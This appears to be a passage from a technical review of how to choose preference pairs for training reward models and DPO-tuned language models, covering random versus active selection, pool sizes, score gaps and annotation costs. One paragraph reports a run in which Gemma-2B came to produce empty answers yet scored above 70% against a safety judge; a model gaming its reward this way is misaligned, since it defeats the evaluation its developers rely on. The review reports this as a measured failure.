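*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is about random selection of pairs in online DPO, and the study trained no reward models on the pairs. In online DPO, the language model keeps generating new completions during training, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on the labeled pairs. Oh and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 examples for each of three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions) and ran most settings with three random seeds.

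Their active rule first picks the prompts on which the language model is most uncertain. From these, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward, and the judge labels them. This resembles best-versus-worst, except that the scores come from the language model being trained. At the start, that model is identical to the reference model, so every completion has a DPO reward of zero and the rule can't rank pairs by their difference. Later differences come only from what the model has learned during the run.

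The researchers used an older reward model (DeBERTa), a recent one (Skywork-Reward-V2), one trained for safety (Beaver) and several versions of GPT-5 as judges. The following counts show which kind of selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model:

| Judge | Comparisons | Random selection higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
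| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the results with GPT-5 are fairly consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% and active selection reached 49.0%, so active selection did not improve on the starting model. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with active selection.

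A useless model could also have a high win rate. In one run with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B's answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks as well. In the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random selection under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it lost less than half a point under either judge.

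They conclude that active selection may prevent collapse in fragile settings, but their other results make this less certain. When DeBERTa judged Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, active selection lost 9.4 points on average, while random selection gained 1.1. With only three seeds, a single collapsed run can produce an average loss this large. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

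Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result does not rule out better ones. DeltaUCB had two advantages over that rule. It used a separately trained reward model to estimate quality, and it chose from completions by 30 different language models. Completions from a single small model are likely to be much more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. West-of-N also drew on a single model, but it had a trained scorer and 64 completions for each prompt.

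### What happens when people supply the labels

None of these experiments had people label both random pairs and best-versus-worst pairs from the same pools. Zhao and Jun used human labels, but the pairs were fixed in advance. People also produced the rankings used for RoleRM, but Ding and colleagues did not train on random pairs.

An older result suggests that clear-cut pairs may be less valuable when people label them. Filtering by confidence improved West-of-N, but Pace and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues got a worse reward model in 2020 when they kept only the human-labelled summary pairs with confident labels. This may be because filtering left less training data. But Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs can be useful when people label them, because a person's judgment of a close pair is a better guide to human preferences than the base model's judgment is.

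A direct test would use a scorer to pick the best and worst completions for each prompt, draw a random pair from the same pool, and have people label both pairs. At Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per human label, labeling both pairs for 10,000 prompts would cost at least $20,000.

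## How many completions should be sampled per prompt?

West-of-N kept improving as its pools grew to 64 completions, while some language models trained with DPO got worse with very large pools. Scoring errors can explain part of such a decline, but Pukdee and colleagues show that pool size matters even when the scorer makes none. With a larger pool, the reward model learns bigger differences between good and bad completions, but some comparisons become very rare.

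To calculate both effects in a small example, suppose a language model has only five possible answers to the question about thunder, each with probability 0.2. Four are the earlier completions A to D. The fifth, E, is "Thunder and lightning have nothing to do with each other" and is worse than D. A pool can contain the same completion more than once.

### The chance of being the best

A completion's quantile F is the probability that a random completion is no better than it. In the example, F is 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for E. F⁻ is the probability that a random completion is strictly worse, which is 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.2 for D and 0 for E.

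The best of N completions is no better than B if all N are no better than B, which has probability F^N. It is strictly worse than B if all N are strictly worse, which has probability (F⁻)^N. The difference is the probability that B itself is the best:

P(best of N) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

For a pool of four, the formula gives B a probability of 0.8⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.28 of being the best completion, compared with 0.59 for A and 0.0016 for E. For a pool of sixteen, A's probability rises to 0.97. The formula assumes that no two different completions are equally good.

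### The reward that the pairs teach

Pukdee and colleagues first analyse a simplified rule, best-versus-independent. The chosen completion is the best of N, but the rejected one is a fresh sample from the language model instead of a member of the pool. Let b(y) be the probability that y is the best of N, and p(y) the probability that the language model produces it. Among all pairs that contain y and z, the share in which y is the chosen completion is

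b(y)p(z) / (b(y)p(z) + b(z)p(y))

Dividing the top and bottom by p(y)p(z) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with strengths b(y)/p(y) and b(z)/p(z). With unlimited data, the loss is therefore lowest when

r(y) = log( b(y) / p(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

For N = 2, this rule makes A the chosen completion in 90% of the pairs of A and E. In the other 10%, the pool contained only copies of E and the fresh sample was A. The rule produces these reversed pairs even though the scorer made no mistake, and they keep the rewards finite.

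The learned rewards put the completions in their true order. Because p = F − F⁻, the ratio b/p equals

(F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻) = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1)

A better completion has a higher F and a higher F⁻, so this sum is larger too. Pukdee and colleagues prove the same result for a version in which the rejected completion is the worst of a separate pool. The reward is then the log of the ratio of a completion's probability of being the best of N to its probability of being the worst.

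The next table gives the rewards in the example, shifted so that E has a reward of 0.

| | Best-versus-independent, N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Best versus worst of a separate pool, N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 51.4 |
| B | 1.9 | 5.2 | 22.2 | 8.4 | 36.8 |
| C | 1.6 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

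The learned margins depend on how common the completions are and how they rank, but not on how much better one is than another. The scorer rated A three points above B and B one point above C, but with best-versus-independent pairs at N = 4, the reward model learns a smaller margin between A and B (0.7) than between B and C (1.0).

Apart from a term that stays bounded, the margin between y and a worse completion z grows in proportion to N:

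margin ≈ N × log( F(y) / F(z) )

Each extra completion in the pool adds about 0.69 to the margin between D and E but only 0.22 to the margin between A and B. Best-versus-independent pairs therefore separate the worst completions most strongly, although a reward model that has to pick the best of a pool needs to separate the top ones. Drawing the rejected completion from the bottom of a separate pool corrects this, because the margins between A and B and between D and E then both grow by 0.92 per completion.

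### Why the practical rules have no such formula

In best-versus-random and best-versus-worst, both completions come from the same pool, so the rejected one is never better than the chosen one. A beats E in every pair containing both, so the rewards can grow without limit, as they can with strict rankings. Their final size depends on what stops them growing, such as a limit built into the reward model or the end of training.

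Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical rules come close to the simplified ones. Assuming that rewards cannot exceed some fixed limit, they measure the average squared difference between the margins learned under the two versions. This difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-versus-random, and at most a constant times ρ^N, where ρ is below 1, for best-versus-worst.

The best-versus-random result holds because a random member of a large pool is almost the same as a fresh sample. In the example, a fresh sample is better than the best of four 11% of the time and the best of sixteen 0.6% of the time. A large pool almost always contains both A and E, so best-versus-worst gives the same pair whether the rejected completion comes from the same pool or a separate one.

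These guarantees are weaker for real language models. The value of ρ depends on the probability of the best and worst completions. It is about 0.8 in the example, but if the best answer appears once in a million samples, ρ is about 0.999999, and ρ^N stays close to 1 for any practical number of samples. The fixed limit on rewards also conflicts with margins that grow with N. At N = 16, the formula makes A's reward 25.7 higher than E's, which corresponds to a preference probability within one hundred-billionth of 1. In practice, the formula is therefore a better guide to the order of the rewards than to their size.

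### Which comparisons disappear

Larger pools concentrate training on fewer comparisons. The shares below are for the practical rules, after removing pairs of identical completions.

| Pair | Either rule, N = 2 | Best-versus-random, N = 4 | Best-versus-random, N = 16 | Best-versus-worst, N = 4 | Best-versus-worst, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10% | 15% | 24% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| A–E | 10% | 15% | 24% | 31% | 94% |
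| B–C | 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| D–E | 10% | 2% | below 0.001% | 2% | below 0.001% |

At N = 16, almost every best-versus-random pair contains A, so the other completions are rarely compared with each other. Almost all best-versus-worst pairs compare A with E. Because a real language model rarely repeats a long answer word for word, the letters can also stand for fifths of its completions, ranked from best to worst.

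Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward models, one can calculate the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest possible ratio of the training average to the test average. If it is low, some two reward models nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree strongly on the test pairs.

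For instance, two reward models may differ only in the reward they give C. If all pairs are equally common in the test set, C appears in 40% of them. With best-versus-worst at N = 16, C appears in only 0.06% of training pairs, so the training data provide little evidence about which model is right. With best-versus-random, C appears in 25% of training pairs, nearly always against A.

With five free rewards and the same test, connectivity is 1 at N = 2. For best-versus-random, it falls to 0.66 at N = 4 and 0.50 at N = 16. It never drops below 0.5, because even the complete star connects each completion to A. For best-versus-worst, it falls to 0.48 at N = 4 and 0.0014 at N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues describe the connectivity of best-versus-independent as exponentially small in N, but they prove this only for a lower bound. Their upper bound contains a term that does not shrink with N, which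 is consistent with the star.

They combine margins and connectivity in a guarantee for pair accuracy. The accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose quantiles are sufficiently far apart, minus an error term proportional to

complexity / (N² × connectivity)

The complexity term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. The N² in the denominator is therefore a strong reason to use large pools when there are few pairs, but larger pools help less when there are many, because the term is already small.

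The guarantee is too loose for calculating the best N for a project. The complexity term also grows exponentially with the limit on rewards, and for the proof to hold, that limit must be high enough to cover the rewards in the formula, which grow with N. This growth could easily outweigh the gain from N². The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off.

### When more pairs make up for smaller pools

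In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used 16 items, each a random list of 128 numbers, as both prompts and completions. The true reward was the similarity between a small, fixed neural network's outputs for the two items. They trained a reward model with the same network shape on best-versus-independent pairs and tested it on all pairs equally.

With few training pairs, larger pools of completions gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, pools of two did at least as well as larger pools. At 131,072 pairs, pools of two beat pools of eight by up to 10 percentage points.

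Comparisons between poor completions probably explain the reversal. About 23% of test pairs contain two completions from the worse half. Such pairs make up about 12% of the training data at N = 2 but only 0.2% at N = 8. The experiment also had far more data than is realistic for language. Sixteen prompts with sixteen completions each allow only 1,920 different comparisons, so each comparison appeared 68 times on average in the largest training set.

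The reversal did not occur with real text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered UltraFeedback prompts, and each reward model was a frozen copy of the same language model with a new linear layer. Larger pools helped when there were few pairs. Their advantage faded as the number of pairs grew, but pools of two never overtook them. Three other language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern, though results varied more between runs when there were few pairs.

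Connectivity also fell with N on UltraFeedback, so comparisons did become more concentrated, but this did less harm. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the test pairs were less evenly spread than in the synthetic data, which would make the missing comparisons matter less. The linear layer may be another reason. If accuracy and clarity separate A from E, a linear reward model can learn the weights of these features from A–E pairs and apply them to B and C, even if no training pair compares those two.

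Best-versus-worst beats best-versus-random when there are few pairs, which fits the theory because best-versus-worst pairs have wider margins. Under the theory, the loss of connectivity should also hurt best-versus-worst more in the long run, but on UltraFeedback the two rules did about equally well when there were many pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues advise developers with cheap labels to use small pools and spend the savings on more pairs. This works only if the extra pairs are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while training on 290,000 carefully curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best open 70-billion-parameter reward model of the time. The uncurated pairs came from a collection rather than from fresh samples for each prompt, so the result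 is not a direct test of the advice.

### Filling the space between two completions

Increasing N widens all the margins. A developer who can influence the language model's output can instead widen particular margins. The margin between two completions depends on their quantiles, which move apart when the language model produces more completions whose quality falls between theirs.

Suppose that an acceptable answer has a quantile of 0.5 and a harmful one has 0.4. Each extra completion in the pool adds log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, to the margin between them. If more mediocre answers move the quantiles to 0.6 and 0.3, the increase is 0.69, about three times as much. Pukdee and colleagues recommend different mixtures for different uses:

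- For safety, the pool should contain many answers that are flawed but not obviously dangerous, since these lie between harmful and acceptable ones.
- For mathematics, it should contain many solutions that are nearly correct. A language model that is too weak mostly produces obvious failures, and one that is too strong mostly produces correct solutions.
- For general use, completions should be spread across the middle and upper range of quality.

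One experiment varied how often completions from a given band of scores entered the pool. Each band covered 30% of the language model's normal output, and the sampling procedure raised that share to about 68% or cut it to about 8%. A reward model was then trained on 512 best-versus-random pairs made from pools of four completions, and the experiment was repeated with ten random seeds.

The clearest results were for safety, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers annotated for harmlessness. Accuracy was highest with more low-scoring completions. Adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially, and removing low-scoring ones also lowered it. The theory predicts this if the low-scoring band contains mostly mediocre answers.

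For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when the researchers removed medium-scoring completions and fell when they added high-scoring ones. This seems to contradict the advice to include more nearly correct solutions. A plausible explanation is that the language model was already strong. Its typical completion scored about 25, the same as the correct solutions in the test, while the wrong solutions averaged about 15. Removing medium-scoring completions therefore increased the share of lower-scoring ones, some of which fell between 15 and 25. The explanation is incomplete because the removal also increased the share of the very best completions.

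On UltraFeedback, adding completions from several bands in the middle and upper range lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that spreading completions out is better than concentrating them. Their conclusion is consistent with the theory, but a developer could hardly have used the theory to predict which band to remove.

Reshaping the pool this way takes additional samples. With the settings in the experiment, raising one band's share means rejecting more than half of the completions, so a pool of four needs about nine samples. Deciding whether to keep a completion also requires a scorer that can place it in the range. Sampling from a weaker or stronger language model would be simpler but less precise.

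### What a pool of sixteen costs a labeller

The advice to use large pools when labels are scarce also comes from the UltraFeedback experiment, in which 2,048 pairs from pools of sixteen matched 8,192 pairs from pools of two. But finding the winners by knockout takes 30,720 comparisons for the large pools and 8,192 for the small ones. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, the large pools would cost about $3,100 to $21,500 and the small ones $800 to $5,700.

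Even this count may understate the annotation work that large pools require. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) assumes that annotation cost is proportional to the number of pairs, and lists as a limitation that some pairs are harder to judge. In a knockout, the later rounds mostly compare strong completions with each other, so these judgments are likely to be slow and unreliable.

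The number of comparisons does not matter if the labeller can see the whole pool and pick the best completion directly. A large pool then saves work if choosing from sixteen completions takes less than four times as long as choosing from two. This may be true of images. Sixteen texts contain eight times as much to read as two, so to choose that quickly the labeller would have to skim or reject some of them after the first line.

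Long prompts make large pools more attractive because the labeller reads the prompt only once per pool. With the invented times used earlier (60 seconds for the prompt, 30 for each completion and 10 for each comparison), a pool of two takes 130 seconds and a pool of sixteen takes 690. Labelling all the large pools would take about 393 hours, compared with about 296 for the small ones. If the prompt took two minutes to read, as it might when the task is to summarise a document, the totals would be about equal.

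With the large pools, a scorer that rates completions one by one has twice as many to rate. Some reward models can instead score several completions in one pass. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents such a model, with 4 billion parameters, for text, images and video. With four completions, it needed up to 4.0 times less computation than scoring them separately. A saving that large is possible only when the shared prompt, such as a video, accounts for nearly all of the input. The saving would be much smaller for short questions with long answers.

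Another way to reduce labelling is to judge only some of the sampled completions. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) calls best-versus-worst inapplicable on a limited annotation budget because it requires annotating all N completions for each prompt. Its method samples N completions but selects only k for annotation, favouring those that are typical of the pool and different from each other. The best and worst of these k form the pair. A developer can then choose separately how many completions to generate and how many to judge.

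### More prompts or more completions?

A developer with a fixed budget can also spend it on more prompts. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, directly compared adding prompts with adding completions per prompt, although they trained language models, not reward models. They started with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs and added two completions per prompt from other language models. An existing reward model ranked all the completions.

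Each column of the table represents 48,000 ranked completions. The values are the average scores a second reward model gave to the trained language models' answers. One training method imitates only the top completion, and the other learns from the whole ranking.

| Language model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 completions | 16,000 prompts, 3 completions | 12,000 prompts, 4 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
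| OPT-1.3B, top completion | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, top completion | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Sampling four completions per prompt for half as many prompts beat sampling two per prompt in all of these comparisons, and also in those with one-eighth as much data. Compared with training on 12,000 prompts with two completions each, OPT-1.3B gained 1.0 point when the number of prompts doubled, and 2.5 points when the number of completions per prompt doubled and the model learned from whole rankings.

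These results probably overstate the value of additional completions for a reward model. A language model trained to imitate the best completion gets a better example when there are four to choose from instead of two, but a reward model does not imitate its training data. The additional completions also came from different language models, so they added variety as well as quantity. Song and colleagues also count completions rather than comparisons. Sorting four completions can take five comparisons, so the last column could need 60,000 comparisons, against 24,000 for the first.

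*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why more completions per prompt cannot always replace more prompts. It compares a reward model that predicts each numerical rating from a scorer with one that predicts the difference between two ratings for the same prompt. Both use squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Some terms in their error bounds shrink with the total number of ratings, while others shrink only with the number of prompts.

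The terms that matter in the error bound depend on the kind of reward model. If the model can be any function from a finite list, part of the bound shrinks only with more prompts, because more completions for the same prompts may provide no information about new prompts. If the reward is a linear function of known features, the bound for reward differences depends on the total number of ratings, provided there are enough prompts. By this bound, 1,000 prompts with sixteen completions each could be as good as 8,000 prompts with two. This may help explain why large pools of completions do well in experiments that train only a linear layer.

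Lee and colleagues also varied the number of completions per prompt. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 completions for each. Three existing reward models rated the completions. The researchers then trained linear reward models on 800 of the prompts, using 2 to 512 rated completions per prompt. For each of the other 200 prompts, each linear model picked the completion it scored highest out of the 1,000. The researchers measured regret, which is how far that completion's rating fell below the highest rating in the pool.

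With 64 or more completions per prompt, learning from differences gave lower regret than learning from individual ratings on all three sets of ratings. At 512 completions, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. This is probably because some prompts receive higher ratings than others whatever the answer, and taking differences cancels that shift.

Differences are useful only if the completions differ in what determines the reward. In a simulation with eight completions per prompt, Lee and colleagues had only 2% of completions fall on the less common side of the contrast that determined the reward. Individual ratings gave slightly lower regret than differences when there were no shifts between prompts, but differences gave much lower regret when the shifts were large.

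The experiment with real text used 800 prompts throughout, so the total number of ratings grew with the number of completions per prompt, from 1,600 to 409,600. The results show when pairs make better use of a large pool, but not whether 512 completions per prompt are a good use of a budget. For pools of more than 32 completions, the researchers trained on a sample of sixteen pairs per completion instead of every possible pair. At 512 completions, this was 8,192 of the 130,816 possible pairs.

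Comparing answers to different prompts can also provide more contrast without sampling more completions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) generated two completions per prompt and found that comparisons across prompts trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when a prompt's completions were very similar. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, which can score any two answers on one scale. A person would find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good explanation of thunder and a mediocre poem.

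A textbook calculation shows how the costs enter the decision. Suppose a quantity varies between prompts with variance V and between completions of the same prompt with variance W. Its average over M prompts with K completions each has a variance of (V + W/K)/M. If a new prompt costs c and each completion costs d, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget has

K = √( (W × c) / (V × d) )

If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs nine times as much as a completion, the best number is three. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) derives a rule for training language models that depends on the same two ratios: within-prompt to between-prompt variance, and prompt cost to completion cost. It also points out that near-duplicate prompts have much the same effect as several completions of one prompt. Neither rule directly gives the best pool size for a reward model, because a reward model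 has to learn to rank completions rather than estimate an average.

Benchmarks for reward models also require choosing how many completions to use per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) varied this number in the test set while keeping the total number of noisy pairwise comparisons fixed. With more completions per prompt, the test better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of N, but the benefit soon faded when the total number of comparisons was small. Additional completions made no significant difference to how well the test predicted the results of reinforcement learning.

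## How should the size of the quality gap be used?

A scorer that rates every completion in the pool shows how far apart two completions are as well as which is better. A developer can use the gap to choose pairs, for instance by discarding near-ties. The developer can also include the gap in the loss, so that a clear win affects the reward model differently from a narrow one.

The score gap, the learned margin and the margin term are different quantities. The score gap is the difference between the scorer's ratings of the two completions, and it is fixed before training starts. The learned margin is the difference between the rewards that the reward model gives them, so it changes with every training update. The margin term is a number that the developer includes in the loss. In the thunder example, A and B have a score gap of 3. If the reward model gives them rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the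 learned margin is 0.8. The developer might choose a margin term of 2 for the pair.

Most experiments on score gaps trained language models with DPO, so they are only indirect evidence for reward models. They are directly useful to developers who align models with DPO, as some still do. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes two Japanese language models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning.

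### What a minimum gap does to the labels

The earlier illustration of a noisy scorer shows what a developer gains and loses by requiring a minimum score gap. In it, quality and the scorer's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. If two scores differ by g, the true difference in quality has a mean of g/2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the label is correct with probability Φ(g/2). Among random pairs with a gap of at least g, the share of correct labels is (1 + Φ(g/2))/2.

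| Minimum score gap | Random pairs kept | Correct labels among pairs exactly at the minimum | Correct labels among all pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 62% | 69% | 85% |
| 2 | 32% | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 13% | 93% | 97% |
| 4 | 5% | 98% | 99% |

Raising the minimum gap from 0 to 1 discards 38% of the pairs, but little is lost because only about 60% of the discarded labels were right, which is not much better than guessing. Raising it from 2 to 3 discards more than half of the remaining pairs, and most of this is good data, since 89% of the discarded labels were right.

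When people rate answers on a coarse scale, even a small minimum gap can discard useful pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate two answers separately on a five-point scale, then state which they preferred and how strongly. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer. A minimum gap of one point would discard all of these. In early experiments, the researchers found that Bradley–Terry reward models trained on pairs derived from the separate ratings performed comparatively poorly. They suspect that annotators who rate answers one at a time have different expectations from annotators who compare them.

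The effect of keeping only confident labels also depends on whether a model or a person supplies them. It helped West-of-N, where a model labelled the pairs, but Stiennon and colleagues got a worse reward model when they tried it with human labels.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless discarded close human pairs as a precaution against noise. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. They also dropped the 10% in which even those three judgments differed by more than two points. A zero average here usually means that annotators disagreed about which answer was better, which is different from a single annotator finding the pair close.

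### How bad the rejected completion should be

When the best completion is paired with the worst, the score gap grows as the pool gets larger. Xiao and colleagues found that this helped DPO at first. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from two completions per prompt to five raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.9% to 45.2%, and the other three language models also improved. The declines described earlier came with much larger pools.

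To find out which end of the pool was responsible, they sampled 200 completions per prompt and marked seven positions in the scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. At each position they took the completion with the nearest score. This gave 21 possible pairings, and they trained four language models on each, producing 84 models. The best results came when the chosen completion was either the highest-scoring one or the one two standard deviations above the mean, and when the rejected completion was two standard deviations below the mean.

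They repeated eleven of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 completions per prompt. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates, against 23.8% before DPO.

| Rejected completion | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
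| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

If the scores are roughly normal, the worst of 400 completions lies about three standard deviations below the mean. With the best completion as the chosen one, replacing the worst with one two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected completion gained 7 points. Using one at the mean instead lost less than 1 of those points. The rejected completion's exact position therefore matters little between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

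A difference of 1 point is probably within the noise. In another test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues aimed for rejected completions three and four standard deviations below the mean. In a normally distributed pool of 200, the completion nearest to either target is usually the worst one, so both sets of pairs must have been nearly identical to the best-versus-worst set. The three win rates were 44.1%, 43.6% and 43.1%.

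This plateau also explains why their practical rule works. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the worst of five random completions as a stand-in for one at two standard deviations below the mean. The worst of five normally distributed scores is in fact only 1.16 standard deviations below on average, and a pool would need about 27 completions for its worst to average two. (The 49.1% that they report for this rule matches the table's figure for the exact position on both versions of the win rate, so the two may come from the same run.)

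Their theoretical explanation for the decline confuses the score gap with the learned margin. They note that the gap between the best and worst of N completions grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. They then insert this gap into the DPO loss, which flattens for large values and so provides little training signal. But the DPO loss depends on the learned margin, which starts at zero for every pair, so a pair with a huge score gap begins with the same gradient strength (0.5) as a close one. The loss flattens only after the model has learned to separate the two completions. Wide gaps may well make this happen sooner, but gap size alone does not explain why a change of one standard deviation at the bottom matters more than a change of two further up. Completions at the very bottom may be different in kind, such as broken or repetitive text, or the scorer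 may have misjudged them.

### Moderate gaps on a ten-point scale

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied the score gap directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 with DPO separately on three sets of 30,000 pairs, with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of at least 4. Each prompt had eight completions, four from Tulu 3 itself and four from other language models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated each completion from 0 to 9.

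Gaps of 2 or 3 gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above gaps of 1 and 5.42 points above gaps of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, they scored 11.8 points above gaps of 4 or more but only 0.2 above gaps of 1. He et al. attribute the results to noise in the pairs with narrow gaps and overfitting to the pairs with wide ones.

Another of their experiments suggests that the quality of the completions explains part of the difference. They kept the distribution of gaps fixed and varied the score of the chosen completion. Training on pairs whose chosen completion scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs whose chosen completion scored 6 or less. A pair rated 9 and 7 is thus more useful for DPO than one rated 3 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 9, the rejected completion can score at most 5 when the gap is 4 or more,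 but up to 8 when the gap is 1. The wide-gap set must therefore have contained worse rejected completions, and the comparison of gaps does not separate the effect of their quality from the effect of the gap.

Their advice on prompts overlaps with their advice on gaps. They rated five completions per prompt and found that prompts with a score variance of at most 1.5 trained better language models than prompts with more varied scores. Five whole-number scores with a variance that small cannot differ by more than 3 points, so the filter rules out wide gaps. It also conflicts with a strict minimum gap, since a developer who uses only the best-versus-worst pair from each prompt and requires a gap of at least 4 would discard every prompt the filter keeps.

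The benefit shrank when He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs:

| Change to the DPO data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from side-by-side scoring | 40.37 | – |
| Score each completion separately | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Prefer moderate score gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Prefer high-scoring completions | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Mix Tulu 3's own completions with others | 44.61 | 0.65 |
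| Prefer prompts with a low score variance | 45.68 | 1.07 |

Choosing moderate gaps contributed the least of the five changes. This is compatible with the larger differences in the separate experiment, because an ordinary dataset already mixes gaps of all sizes and has few of the problems of a dataset with only wide gaps.

### The gap relative to the difference in wording

Two completions with a wide score gap often differ in style, length and layout as well as quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the score gap by a measure of how much the texts differ:

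(σ(score gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one completion into the other. The difference in log-probability is an absolute value, computed under the language model before DPO. Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 99. Its ratio is 0.01/500, or 0.00002. A second pair has a smaller score gap of 0.03, but its edit distance is 200 and its log-probability difference is 49. Its ratio is 0.0075/250, or 0.00003, so it is preferred.

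These gaps are realistic for ArmoRM, the reward model that Huang and Goyal used as scorer, and for gaps this small, σ(gap) − 0.5 is almost exactly a quarter of the gap. With a scorer that rates out of ten, gaps of 4 and 7 would give 0.48 and 0.50, so the choice between the two pairs would depend almost entirely on which pair's texts were more alike. Anyone who reuses the formula needs to rescale the scores first.

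Huang and Goyal trained several language models with DPO on many pair sets and compared each set's average ratio with the gain in win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59. The score gap alone had a correlation of 0.43, weaker than that of the edit distance (−0.51) or the log-probability difference (−0.55). The source of the completions may explain part of the ratio's correlation. Pairs sampled from the language model being trained had the highest average ratios, but on-policy data may help DPO for other reasons.

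Re-pairing the same completions is a cleaner test because it holds their source fixed. From five completions per prompt, Huang and Goyal selected the pair with the highest ratio instead of pairing the best with the worst. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own completions and from 19.4% to 21.7% with completions from Mistral 7B. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained 1.9 points with Mistral's completions but almost nothing with its own (22.36% against 22.41%). Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's completions were so similar that best-versus-worst pairs left little to improve.

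With Llama 3.2's own completions, the new pairs had a 15% smaller score gap on average, but their edit distance also fell by 18% and their log-probability difference by almost half. When Huang and Goyal removed the score gap from the formula and selected pairs only for similarity, Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the result on Arena-Hard, so the experiment does not show how best to measure the difference between texts.

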